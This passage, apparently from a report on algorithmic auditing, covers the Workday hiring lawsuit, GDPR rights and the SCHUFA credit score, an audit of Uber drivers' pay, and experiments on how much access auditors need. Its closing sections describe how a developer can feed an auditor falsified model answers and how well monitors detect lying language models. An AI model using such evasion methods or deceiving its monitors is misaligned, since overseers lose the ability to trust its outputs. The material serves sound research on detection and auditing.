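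**Customers' applicant data.** A party to a US lawsuit must produce documents in its "possession, custody, or control". Judge Beeler interpreted control as a legal right to obtain the data on demand. Under Workday's contract, customers own their data and can go to court to stop Workday from disclosing it. The plaintiffs pointed to a clause that allows disclosure under a court order, but Beeler decided that this did not give Workday control. The ruling made it harder to check the sample and the data, but the plaintiffs could still ask the employers for the data.

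Workday uses the same AI tools to hire its own staff, so Beeler ordered it to produce its EEO-1 reports and its filings with the Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs, which monitors federal contractors. She considered them relevant to what Workday knew about possible disparities. The documents let the plaintiffs examine part of the sample at one employer. But an EEO-1 report counts a company's employees by job category, race and sex. It leaves out rejected applicants, so the plaintiffs cannot calculate a selection rate from it, and it omits the ages that the collective claim depends on.

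### Employers point back to Workday

By the time of the May order, the plaintiffs had subpoenaed some employers. According to Maatman and colleagues, several told them to get the data from Workday. Beeler noted the problem and encouraged everyone to work together.

On 24 June, Lin upheld the privilege ruling. She had also asked for another look at whether Workday possessed the applicant data, regardless of who controlled them, because the data were on its servers. In July the court decided that Workday did not possess them. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*, explains that each customer's data are in a separate, password-protected account that the contract prohibits Workday from freely accessing.

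The plaintiffs can still subpoena the employers one at a time, but each employer may object, and each may have recorded different information or deleted some of it. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) warns employers that they may have to produce data that the vendor does not, and advises them to keep more than the application forms. A court or regulator may infer adverse impact if the records needed to measure it are missing.

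### Should bias tests be privileged?

Privilege may encourage companies to look harder for bias. If a vendor suspects that a feature marks down older applicants, its lawyers can order a demanding test, and the vendor can fix the problem without creating evidence for a lawsuit. Without that protection, it might prefer an easy test or none. The New York employers that paid for audits and then declined to post them may also have feared giving plaintiffs evidence.

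But privilege may also hide the only tests that anyone has run with full access to a system. The plaintiffs said Workday had waived its privilege by advertising its bias testing in a public "AI Fact Sheet", by failing to keep audit data from 2023 and 2024, and by showing an outside auditor its 2023 test data for Spotlight. Beeler disagreed, and held that publicly mentioning the tests did not waive the privilege. Houston Harbaugh adds that Workday had not argued in court that its tools were unbiased, and that a company relying on favourable results might have to disclose the data behind them, so secrecy could also limit Workday's defence.

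Lawyers already advise other companies to follow Workday's example. Maatman and colleagues recommend running bias tests under lawyers' direction. Houston Harbaugh cautions that routine compliance tests would probably not be privileged, and suggests keeping them separate from tests done for legal advice. Laws that require published audits should therefore still produce some public evidence. But a company could study each job under privilege and publish only an audit that pools the jobs, if the law allows that.

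The case for privilege is strongest when outsiders can get the raw data and run their own tests. Here, the court protected Workday's tests and, in the same order, denied the plaintiffs the applicant data they would need to run their own.

### The November 2026 filings

The plaintiffs have asked to bring nationwide class claims of discrimination based on race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed that request and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block Group Lawsuit* (2026) summarises both filings. Workday argues that for the overwhelming majority of those people, there is no evidence that its AI scored them. It also says that employers made the decisions, using features that two companies had built and each customer configured.

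Some of these arguments rely on gaps in the plaintiffs' data. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data obtained so far do not contain it. In 2025 Lin had suggested using graduation year as a proxy to identify people to notify about the lawsuit. A proxy can also help measure a disparity, but its errors usually make the disparity look smaller. Suppose a tool recommends 40% of older applicants and 50% of younger ones, an impact ratio of 0.80. If 20% of the people in each recorded age group belong in the other, the records will show rates of 42% and 48%, and a ratio of 0.88.

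Workday also says that plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had turned on a challenged feature and the nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features had no effect, because people who join a lawsuit about rejection will mostly have been rejected everywhere. A better comparison would include successful applicants. If older applicants advanced at 70% of the younger applicants' rate where a feature was on, and at 90% where it was off, the feature would be a plausible cause of the larger gap. Employers that use the feature might still differ from the others in other ways, so the plaintiffs would also need to know what jobs each employer was filling and what criteria it had set.

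Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. She will consider whether the plaintiffs can sue together, not whether Workday's tools discriminate. If she breaks up the collective and the class action does not go ahead, the collective's members will have to pursue their age claims individually. Few people could afford to gather records from many employers on their own. Workday denies liability, and no court has found that its tools discriminated against anyone.

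### When several companies build one system

The evidence is split in much the same way in other hiring systems. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) reviews research and three sets of regulations. It finds that vendors design the algorithms but have little information about how customers use them, while employers choose the settings but cannot inspect the algorithms.

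Bias can also come from how the parts interact. In a hypothetical example, an employer uses a CV parser from one company and a matching model from another, and interviews everyone the model rates as strong. The job requires ten skills, and a strong rating requires at least nine. Among 100 older and 100 younger applicants, 10 in each group have all ten skills and 20 have exactly nine. The parser misses one required skill on every older applicant's CV, perhaps because of how the CVs are laid out. As a result, 30 younger applicants get interviews but only 10 older ones do, an impact ratio of 0.33.

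The parser's maker may not notice, because if applicants have an average of seven of the ten skills, the parser still finds 93% of the skills they have. The matching model gives the same rating to any two people with the same list of skills, so it passes a paired test. The employer applies one rule to everyone. If it recorded age, it could find the gap by comparing interview rates by age, but it would need help from both suppliers to trace the cause.

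Sharma and Molamohammadi go further and argue that even if everyone cooperated, no single party could see enough to audit the whole system. That seems too strong if cooperation includes sharing data, because an auditor with the parser's output, the ratings and the interview decisions could find the fault in this example. Sharma and Molamohammadi themselves recommend auditing complete systems as employers use them, and they also want vendors to disclose how they approach fairness.

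Existing rules often give duties to a party that lacks the information to carry them out. New York's hiring law makes the employer responsible for the audit, but Sharma and Molamohammadi point out that a vendor can refuse to take part by citing trade secrets. CDF Labor Law advises employers to negotiate access to applicant records, scores and any bias test results before they sign a contract. An employer with those rights could investigate its own use of a tool, but it would still need other employers' records to find out whether a problem it found also occurs elsewhere.

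## What the people scored can demand: credit scores and Uber drivers' records

The job applicants suing Workday have to ask a US court for the records they need. In the European Union and the UK, people can demand their own records directly from the company that holds them. Volunteers have used this right to investigate Germany's best-known credit score and how Uber pays its drivers. But each person gets only their own data, so anyone who wants to compare groups has to persuade many people to pool theirs.

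### Access and automated decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since 2018, and the UK kept very similar rules when it left. Article 15 lets a person demand a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them, and ask where the data came from and who has received it. This is called a subject access request. The organisation normally has a month to reply and cannot charge for the first copy.

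Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal effects or affect someone to a similar degree, such as the automatic refusal of an online loan application. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The person can generally ask for a human to review the decision, give their side and contest the result.

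If Article 22 covers a decision, the person affected can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15. A company may have to disclose much less if it can show that an employee made the decision. Credit bureaus could therefore argue that they had to disclose little, because they only calculated scores and banks decided what to do with them.

### SCHUFA's secret score

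SCHUFA, a private German credit bureau, holds data on about 68 million people, and around 11,000 companies can consult it, according to *Neuerungen bei der Schufa*, a guide from the consumer finance site Biallo (Jäger, 2026). A poor score can prevent someone from getting a loan, a flat, a phone contract or the option to pay for an online order after delivery.

Before 2026 SCHUFA calculated six scores for different industries, such as banks, telecoms firms and mail-order companies. It matched each person with a group of people who had had similar records in the past. Consumers knew some of the factors, which according to Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg, a consumer advice centre, included the number of bank accounts, credit cards, mobile contracts and house moves. But in 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that SCHUFA could keep secret how much weight it gave each one.

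Consumers could also look up a "basic score", which combined the industry scores and gave the bank score a weight of 40%. SCHUFA has since explained that it never passed this score to companies, so the score played no part in any decision. Someone who checked it before applying for a loan saw a different number from the one the bank would see.

In 2018 two campaign groups, AlgorithmWatch and the Open Knowledge Foundation Germany, tried to work out SCHUFA's scoring formula. Their project, OpenSCHUFA, asked people to obtain their files through subject access requests and upload a copy. A few thousand did, and data journalists at *Der Spiegel* and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk analysed the files. They found that some people had poor scores even though SCHUFA held no negative information about them.

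A few reliable files can show that some people have poor scores without ever having defaulted, but not how common such cases are. OpenSCHUFA's volunteers had heard of the campaign and cared enough to take part, which biased the sample. If 5% of adults had a poor score without ever having defaulted, and they were three times as likely as other people to upload their files, they would make up about 14% of the sample. The files also contained scores from only one point in time and didn't record whether people later paid their bills, so nobody could use them to test how accurate the scores were.

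### Who has to explain a score

The EU Court of Justice ruled on the bureaus' argument on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. When she asked SCHUFA for an explanation, it told her the score and described its method in general terms, but refused to disclose which information it had used and how that information was weighted. She complained to the regional data protection authority, which took no action, and a German court referred the case to the EU Court.

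The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The judges worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the bank would owe the customer an explanation but wouldn't know how the bureau had calculated the score. The bureau would know, but wouldn't have to tell her. The plaintiffs in the Workday case met a similar problem when the vendor and the employers each told them to ask the other for data.

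The ruling leaves unclear what "draws strongly" means. If a bank refuses everyone below a fixed score, the bureau has in effect made the decision. If a loan officer weighs the score against income, savings and existing debts, and often approves people with poor scores, the bureau has a better case that Article 22 does not apply. Applicants usually can't tell how the bank used their score, because the evidence is in its files on other customers.

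### Trade secrets and the duty to explain

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check by the bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria. On 27 February 2025, the EU Court held in case C-203/22 that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles the bureau had actually applied to her data.

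Sending her a complicated formula or a detailed description of every step in the calculation would not be enough. The Court suggested that a bureau could instead explain how far a change in the person's data would have changed the result. For example, it could tell an applicant that she would have got the contract if she had lived at her address for two more years. She could then check the date on file and see whether an error had changed the result. Glenn Rodríguez, the prisoner who found a mistake on his COMPAS form, could not show that it had affected his score.

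If a bureau still argues that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which must weigh the person's right to an explanation against the bureau's interest in secrecy case by case. The EU Court ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would endanger a business secret. The federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv) likewise argues in *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) that German bureaus cannot refuse an explanation simply by mentioning trade secrets.

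Credit bureaus have some reason to worry about explaining their scores. One explanation reveals little about a formula, but a campaign like OpenSCHUFA could collect thousands and reconstruct much of it. Applicants might also learn to raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay. But a judge can examine the formula in private and order the bureau to disclose only what affected one applicant. And a competitor that learned all the weights would still lack the repayment records it needs to build and update its own model.

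German courts are still deciding how fully SCHUFA had to explain its calculations to people under its old system. On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice set aside the judgments in four cases on this question and sent the cases back to Dresden for new hearings, according to ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026). Since 20 November 2026 SCHUFA has had to disclose what influences its score most, according to Schaaf's *Schufa* (2026). The new provision requiring this, section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, also regulates which data a bureau may use.

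### Calculating a score from the published points

After the first EU ruling, SCHUFA said it would make its method easier to understand. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, SCHUFA planned to introduce a new model in 2025. The new score arrived on 17 March 2026 and uses 12 criteria. *The new SCHUFA score*, from the bank BBVA, says the old score used about 250 data points, while *Neuer Schufa-Score* (Hesse, 2026) says it used around 100 criteria. They may be counting different things.

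SCHUFA calls the result the world's first completely transparent credit score. Anyone can calculate it by looking up the points for each criterion and adding them. Suppose a 26-year-old who has always paid her bills moved eight months ago to start a new job. She has had the same bank account, with an overdraft, for four years and has never borrowed money or had a credit card. In the past year she asked one bank about a new account, and two online shops checked her credit.

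| Criterion | Possible points | Her record | Her points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100–264 | None | 264 |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0–69 | Four years | 23 |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0–81 | No card | 24 |
| Time at current address | 0–94 | Eight months | 6 |
| Age of newest credit line | 0–36 | No credit line | 36 |
| Enquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards, past year | 0–117 | One | 82 |
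| Enquiries from outside banking, past year | 0–99 | Two | 71 |
| New instalment loans, past year | 0–66 | None | 66 |
| Longest remaining term of an instalment loan | 0–61 | No loan | 61 |
| Record on instalment loans | 0–19 | No loan | 9 |
| Mortgage, or guarantee for one | 0–55 | None | 0 |
| Identity check | 0–38 | Done | 38 |
| **Total** | **100–999** | | **680** |

A SCHUFA score of 680 is "acceptable", a band that runs from 642 to 708 according to the expatriate guide Expatica. "Good" starts at 709 and "outstanding" at 776. SCHUFA's scale runs from 100 to 999, and the lowest and highest possible points for the 12 criteria add up to exactly those numbers, so a hidden thirteenth criterion could not affect the published score.

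She can also work out what would change her score. If she had stayed at an address where she had lived for ten years, she would have 63 points for that criterion instead of 6, and her score would be 737, or "good". If she now gets her first credit card, she will lose 24 points, because the table gives 24 to people without a card and none to people who have had one for less than six months. The new contract would also reduce her points for enquiries from 82 to 44, unless it comes within 28 days of her earlier enquiry. Both losses together would lower her score to 618, below the "acceptable" band, even though she has missed no payments.

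A past default matters much more. Someone who has just settled one gets 100 points instead of 264, rising to 135 after a year and 152 after two. SCHUFA deletes the entry after three years, and that deletion alone raises the person's score by 112 points. Under the old system, a consumer could have seen such a jump but not worked out why it happened.

### What outsiders still cannot check

People can use the published points to check their own records and the addition, but not whether the points are right. SCHUFA justifies the address criterion by saying that people who have lived at their address for only a short time are more likely to have trouble paying. To test whether 94 points is a reasonable reward for staying at an address for 20 years, an outsider would need repayment records for people who differ in how long they have stayed but are otherwise similar.

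An outsider would also need to know whose records SCHUFA used to set the points and how it defined a default. A model that predicts missed phone bills well may be poor at predicting unpaid car loans. The selective-labels problem applies here too, because companies learn how people repay only if they have given them credit. SCHUFA replaced percentages with points to make the score clearer, but this also made it harder to test, because 680 points is not a probability that can be compared with an actual default rate.

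SCHUFA does not calculate a score for people with an unpaid default, or for people without a bank contract whom it has had on file for less than six months. An auditor who collected scores would miss both groups, including many people who had recently moved to Germany.

Group differences are another gap. SCHUFA has said that its new score does not use age, sex, origin or name, though the older industry scores used date of birth. But several of the new criteria reward people for having had something, such as a bank contract, for a long time, which young people can't have done. Someone who signed a first bank contract at 18 gets at most 23 of the 69 points for that criterion at 22, and can't get all 69 until 38. A 22-year-old can still get a high score, because the three criteria based on the age of a bank contract, a credit card and an address make up only 244 of the 999 points.

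SCHUFA answers the criticism by saying that two-thirds of people aged 18 to 25 have a "good" or "outstanding" score, but that figure has to be compared with the one for older people. If 70% of people over 50 reach the same bands, the ratio of the younger group's rate to the older group's is 0.95, but if 90% do, it is 0.74. Even a large gap could reflect a real difference in how often people default. To check, an auditor would compare the default rates of younger and older people with the same score, much as Obermeyer and colleagues compared the health of black and white patients. The auditor could make this comparison from subject access requests only if many people shared both their scores and whether they later defaulted.

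### Complaints about the new score

vzbv reviewed reports that people had made to German consumer advice centres between March and May 2026. Advisers write up cases they find especially striking, so the reports can't show how common a problem is. People complained that their rating had dropped when the new system began, though nothing about their finances had changed. Others thought the criteria punished sensible behaviour, such as moving to a cheaper bank.

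One man had more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts, but his score was 695. The calculation may well have been correct, since none of the 12 criteria measures income or savings. His complaint is about the choice of criteria, and he could identify the problem only because SCHUFA had published them. Several other complaints were about incorrect data. Another man wanted SCHUFA to correct its record of how long he had lived at his address, and reported that it would do so only if he bought and supplied a registration certificate. SCHUFA also didn't tell him where the wrong date had come from. As the worked example shows, an error in that date can move someone into a different band.

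Other complainants had asked for an explanation and received only general information about the method, or no reply. vzbv concluded that the scoring had structural defects in its fairness and in how easily people could understand it. Selected complaints are weak evidence of unfairness, which needs data on groups. They are better evidence that a public table of points does not by itself get someone a useful answer about a disputed entry.

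SCHUFA replies that nobody should compare the old basic score with the new one, because it has added criteria and changed how much each one counts. It has also tried to make shopping around lower people's scores less, by counting several enquiries within 28 days as one. SCHUFA says enquiries now make up about 20% of the score, down from 40% of the old bank score. The 20% figure fits the published points, since the two criteria for enquiries can contribute at most 216 of the 999 points, or 22%. But someone who switches banks twice in a year, a few months apart, still loses at least 73 points.

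A German consumer advice centre thinks the complaint that the new Schufa score is unfair to young people is only partly justified, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Ist der neue Schufa-Score ungerecht gegenüber Jüngeren?*. Regional banks look at factors besides the score when they assess their customers.

### Which score the company sees

The score a person can calculate may not be the one a company uses. SCHUFA reported that about 25% of the companies that had used its industry scores were using the new one, including eight of its 100 largest score customers. It expected about 50% of all customers and 25 of the top 100 to be using it by the end of 2026. Banks generally need their supervisor's approval before they change scores, so SCHUFA has given companies until the end of 2028 to switch. Christine Steffen of the consumer advice centre in North Rhine-Westphalia objects that in the meantime,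 people cannot tell which score a company has applied to them or how SCHUFA produced it.

Other scores may remain after the transition ends. In September 2026 the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* found that SCHUFA offers further models, some of them more complex, including a separate score for mortgages. According to ntv's *Bericht* (2026), consumers cannot see these scores. Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026) reports that SCHUFA rejected the criticism that it was less transparent than it claimed. Companies can get additional credit data from SCHUFA on request.

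A lender may have good reasons to want a special mortgage score, since a 30-year loan carries different risks from a phone contract. But the applicant then needs an explanation of that score, which the public table does not provide. The vzbv has asked whether the new German law will reliably cover all such external scores.

### Pooling the records of 258 Uber drivers

Uber used to charge UK passengers by time and distance and keep a fixed share of the fare, first 20% and later 25%. In early 2023 it introduced "dynamic pricing" in London, and drivers' accounts suggest it had reached the whole country by that summer. The passenger's fare and the driver's pay now vary separately from trip to trip, depending on place, time, the chance of a cancellation and other factors that Uber has not disclosed. Drivers can't see what a passenger paid, and Uber forbids them to ask.

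But the passengers' fares were in the data that Uber had to give drivers on request. Binns, Stein and colleagues used this data to audit Uber's pay system without the company's cooperation (*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, 2025). They worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that makes subject access requests for gig workers. The 258 drivers in the study had authorised the non-profit to request their records, and volunteered the results for the research. The data covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

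At a workshop, fifteen drivers helped the researchers choose what to measure, including hourly pay, waiting time and Uber's share of the fare. The University of Oxford's research ethics committee approved the study.

Each reply typically contained 40 to 45 files. No number linked a payment to a trip, so the researchers matched payments to trips by time. Until February 2022, the "original fare" field held the price the passenger paid. For the next year it appeared to hold something else, and the entries for Uber's commission disappeared. The researchers confirmed the field's meaning with drivers and left the affected year out of their analysis of Uber's share. Someone with only the files could have mistaken the change for a sudden shift in how much Uber was keeping.

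### What the drivers' records showed

A driver's hourly pay depends on whether waiting counts as work. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court upheld a tribunal's view that it does, but Uber pays drivers only for travelling to a passenger and carrying them. Binns and colleagues therefore calculated hourly pay with and without waiting time, before deducting costs such as fuel and insurance.

| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After |
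|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, counting waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Hourly pay, not counting waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's share of the fare, mean | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's share of the fare, median | 25% | 29% |
| Uber's revenue per hour of a driver's trips, after paying the driver | £8.47 | £11.70 |

After adjusting for inflation, drivers' pay fell by 14% between the year before the change and the year after it if waiting counts as work, and by 3% if it does not, so most of the loss came from longer waits. In most months since 2023, drivers spent more time waiting for a trip than carrying passengers.

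The two figures for Uber's share explain why the company and its drivers could disagree about it. Before the study appeared, the press reported that Uber sometimes took as much as 47% of a fare. A spokesman replied that this was not the case when averaged over a week, and that Uber's share had been stable for many years. I have found no reply from Uber to the study itself. The unchanged mean of 25% supports the company's claim, but it gives every trip the same weight, and Binns and colleagues found that Uber tended to take a larger share of higher fares. If Uber keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, the mean of the two percentages is 25%, but Uber has kept £17 of the £50 that passengers paid, or 34%.

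The University of Oxford's *New Oxford research reveals Uber’s algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers worse* (2025) reports that Uber's commission rose from around 25% to 29%, but omits that 29% is the median. Uber calculates its share differently in the weekly figures it now gives drivers, deducting passenger discounts and third-party fees. If the full fare is £20, the driver gets £14 and Uber gives the passenger a £4 discount, the researchers would count £6 as Uber's share and Uber would count £2.

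The 38% rise in Uber's hourly revenue needs more caution. It is the change from January 2020–February 2022 to March 2023–October 2024, and Binns and colleagues do not mention adjusting it for inflation, which was high in the UK between those periods. The figure also leaves out Uber's other costs, such as staff and computing, so it is not profit.

The evidence that pay became unpredictable is mixed. Binns and colleagues trained models on one year's trips, using more than 60 variables, and tested how well they predicted pay in another year. They scored the predictions with R-squared, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model no better than guessing the average, and negative for a worse one. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022 trips, but one trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on 2023 trips. The researchers attribute the collapse mainly to dynamic pricing, which they think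 made drivers' experience less useful. But their model trained on 2017 trips scored 0.79 on 2023 trips, and the one trained on 2019 trips scored 0.83 on 2024 trips. Older pay patterns evidently still helped predict pay, so unstable models or the changes in Uber's records may explain part of the collapse.

### Who volunteered, and what that changes

The UK has about 100,000 Uber drivers, so the study covered roughly one in 400. Drivers who sign up with a group that campaigns for their rights may be more likely to have had trouble with Uber. The proportion of men in the sample was similar to that in other sources. 58% of the sampled drivers were under 40, compared with 52% in a 2019 study that had access to Uber's own data and 32% among all London private-hire drivers. Even a sample that matches the population in age and sex can contain too many people whose pay fell.

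Among the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 (82%) earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. If half of all drivers in the country earned less, and those drivers were four times as likely to volunteer for the study as the rest, then 80% of the volunteers would have earned less. The study can't rule this out, so its 82% is weak evidence of how many drivers earned less nationally.

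Self-selection matters less for some of the other results. Volunteering does not change what Uber charged for a trip, so the records are good evidence that its share exceeded 50% on some journeys. Following the same drivers over time also removes differences between people who joined Uber at different dates. But pay could also have fallen because more drivers joined, demand changed, or drivers responded to the new system by accepting different trips. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate these effects from dynamic pricing.

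The researchers published their code and data, so others can check the analysis. Repeating the study would be harder, because Worker Info Exchange had to recruit drivers, press platforms for complete replies and store years of sensitive records. Data requests like these often lead to complaints to regulators or legal action. The researchers therefore also want companies to publish more information. Colorado, for example, has passed a law requiring platforms to tell drivers the fare, distance and direction before they accept a trip.

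### The fine for deactivating drivers

Drivers' requests for their data also contributed to one of the largest fines yet under the GDPR. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital-rights group, helped French drivers seek information about automated decisions that affected their work. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, filed a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch data protection authority took over the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French data protection authority.

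The Dutch authority had already fined Uber €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly, and €290 million in 2024 for transferring personal data outside the EU. On 17 August 2026 it fined the company another €824,990,000 for automated decisions. Uber's systems had temporarily suspended drivers suspected of fraud, for example because they seemed to have taken a detour to raise the fare, and had suspended others for low customer ratings, in some cases permanently. The authority found that no human had taken part in these decisions, which left drivers unable to earn money through the app.

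Uber announced that it would appeal. According to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company argues that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it has never automated permanent deactivations. It also calls the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. The case, however, covers events from 2018 to 2022 and includes suspensions for suspected fraud. The authority set the fine as a fraction of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, not as a sum for each driver.

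The authority did not need to establish whether Uber's fraud detection was accurate or its customer ratings were fair. Under Article 22, it only had to find that a computer had made a serious decision alone and that no exception with proper safeguards applied. This makes the rule easier to enforce than one that requires an audit of the model, but a company could comply by adding a human reviewer and still use an inaccurate system. The review has to be meaningful, so an employee who approves every suspension without looking at the evidence would not satisfy the law.

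Six years passed between the complaint and the fine, and the appeal may take several more. The fine does not go to the drivers, but PersonalData.io is preparing a class action to seek compensation for them.

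## How much access an auditor needs

The auditors of Uber and of Rotterdam's welfare model used whatever access they could get, so their audits do not show which kind of access a law should require. Researchers and auditors disagree on this question, and in 2026 two teams ran experiments to measure how much different kinds of access help.

### The dispute over black-box access

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access, which lets auditors only submit inputs and read outputs, is not enough for a rigorous audit. Auditors cannot try every possible input, so they have to guess which ones will expose a fault. They also cannot test one component separately, such as a filter that screens inputs before they reach the model. A developer who knows the test cases can correct the model's answers to those cases and leave the underlying fault in place. When a black-box audit does find a problem,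 it gives little help in explaining or fixing it.

Cathy O'Neil, whose company sells black-box audits, disputed these arguments in *Black box auditing is fine*, a 2024 post on her blog, mathbabe. She thinks an auditor should establish whether a system treats some group badly and leave it to others to find out why. If the system consistently passes a well-designed set of discrimination tests, she does not think it matters how it reaches its decisions. She adds that combining the two jobs would create a conflict of interest, because someone paid to fix problems has a reason to find problems, or to find only fixable ones.

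The disagreement is partly about what "black-box" means. O'Neil uses all the historical data she can get on how a system treated real people, so she does not have to guess at inputs. Companies give her these records, or regulators demand them. A lender may tamper with the records, but once it learns what the auditor will test, it cannot change whom it has already refused. Journalists and rejected applicants rarely have such records, so her defence of black-box audits does not cover the access that most outsiders have.

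Her argument also depends on the auditor choosing the right test. She mentions the hospital algorithm that disadvantaged black patients as an example of what an audit should catch, but that disparity appeared only when Obermeyer and colleagues compared the patients' health instead of their costs. An auditor who knows that a model predicts cost has a reason to make that comparison.

Cen and Alur take a middle position, that auditors should have at least black-box access. They compare it to crash-testing a car, which shows how the car behaves without anyone taking it apart. The same test works after a company rebuilds its model. But auditors cannot learn from queries what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and both may matter in court. Cen and Alur suggest treating an audit as a hypothesis test in which the law sets the starting presumption. If the presumption is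 that a lender complies, the auditor can calculate how much evidence would overturn it, and then ask for the access needed to collect that evidence.

### An experiment with 1,650 small models

Nobody knows the true size of the disparity in a commercial system, so nobody can check how accurately an auditor has measured it. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, avoided this problem by training their own systems, 1,650 small neural networks that made yes-or-no decisions about artificial people. Each person had five recorded features: membership in one of two groups, and four other numbers.

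The auditor had to estimate the fairness gap, the difference between the shares of the two groups that get a "yes". If a model approves 50% of one group and 35% of the other, the gap is 0.15. The researchers rewarded gaps while training some models and penalised them while training others, so the gaps varied widely. They then measured each model's true gap on 10,000 artificial people.

The auditor was another neural network. The researchers trained it on 1,155 of the models, supplying the correct answers, and tested it on 253 others. They varied its size, how many queries it could make, and how much of each model it could inspect. At the lowest level of access, it received only the model's decisions. Higher levels added the raw score behind each decision, and then the values in the model's hidden layers, which are the intermediate results it calculates between input and output.

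| Resource | Range tested | Reduction in the average error |
|---|---|---|
| Queries per estimate | 4 to 100 | 0.04 to 0.10 |
| Size of the auditing network | 500 to 200,000 adjustable numbers | 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Access to the model | Decisions only to all hidden layers | 0.01 to 0.03 |

The figure for queries applies to auditing networks with at least 10,000 adjustable numbers. Suppose a regulator allows a gap of 0.05 and a model's true gap is 0.15. Reducing the auditor's error by 0.10 could determine whether the auditor detects the violation, but reducing it by 0.02 probably would not.

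The number of queries matters because the fairness gap is a difference between two averages. Suppose a model approves half of each group, and an auditor checks its decisions on 50 people from each. The standard error of the estimated gap is √[0.5 × 0.5 × (1/50 + 1/50)], or 0.10, so the auditor could easily find a gap of 0.10 where none exists. Sampling 500 people from each group reduces the standard error to 0.03, whereas inspecting the model's hidden layers does not increase the sample size.

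The result for computing power is harder to apply to real audits, because counting decisions by group takes very little computing. In the main version of the experiment, 100 queries gave the auditing network 5,450 numbers to process, and the smallest networks had only one neuron in each layer. Part of the benefit of a larger network therefore comes from the auditor's design.

The artificial data also left out most of the difficulties in the earlier cases. Every record was complete, and the auditor always knew each person's group. The auditor drew its queries from the same population the researchers had used to measure the true gap. Half the queries came from each group, so neither group was too small to measure. The models had five inputs, while Rotterdam's had 315. The task concerned decisions rather than outcomes, so selective labels could not affect it.

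The experiment did not vary access to training data, documentation or logs, though Goyal and colleagues suggest doing so in future work. The results are good evidence that an auditor can estimate a gap in selection rates without seeing inside a model, but they do not show whether Casper and colleagues are right that auditors should be given documents and data.

### When a company gives false answers

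An auditor who submits queries usually has to trust that the answers come from the system the company really uses. Cen and Alur saw an advantage in auditing software rather than human recruiters, who can hide their preferences when they know someone is testing them. They wrote that the results of black-box AI audits "are guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice, but this is true only if nobody can change the answers before they reach the auditor. The reporters in Amsterdam had to trust that nobody could.

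Cen and her co-authors examined this risk in their second experiment, using another 1,500 small models. For each query, the developer reported either the model's real response or its response to a different person. The substitute was the most similar person for whom the model had made the opposite decision with similar confidence. A company could use the same trick to hide its rejection of an older applicant by reporting the result for a similar younger applicant it had accepted.

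The researchers measured detection with the AUC, the chance that the auditing network rates a false response as more suspicious than an honest one. When the auditor saw only the decisions, the AUC stayed at about 0.50, no better than guessing, however many queries the auditor had. A "yes" on its own is a plausible answer for almost anyone unless the auditor already knows how the model works.

Adding raw scores raised the AUC by an average of 0.08. The hidden layer closest to the output added 0.06, the middle one almost nothing, and the one closest to the input 0.05. Together these gains brought the average AUC to about 0.69. That average includes versions in which the auditing network had learned from only one query per model. Detection improved as the number of queries per model rose to about 100, but even full access did not make false answers easy to catch.

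Detection also depends on how carefully the company cheats. When the researchers simply chose the most similar person who had received the opposite decision, that person was usually close to the model's cut-off, and an auditor with the raw scores could detect the false responses almost perfectly. The researchers did not test cases where the company invents the hidden values or gives the auditor a different model.

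An auditor who gets only decisions can still look for falsified answers by comparing the answers with independent evidence. If a lender's answers imply that it approves 40% of older applicants, but letters collected from 500 randomly chosen older applicants show that it approved 25%, either the answers or the auditor's test cases are faulty. If a system accepts applications from the public, an auditor can also apply without identifying itself.

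A third experiment tested whether an auditing network could detect when large language models were lying. Access to one hidden layer raised the AUC by an average of 0.13, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With full access and the most data, the AUC was 0.99 on the type of lie the network had learned from, but only 0.67 on other types. For some of those other types, more access or more data made detection worse. A high detection rate in a vendor's own tests may therefore be weak evidence of how well the method works on other kinds of deception.

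### How many queries are enough

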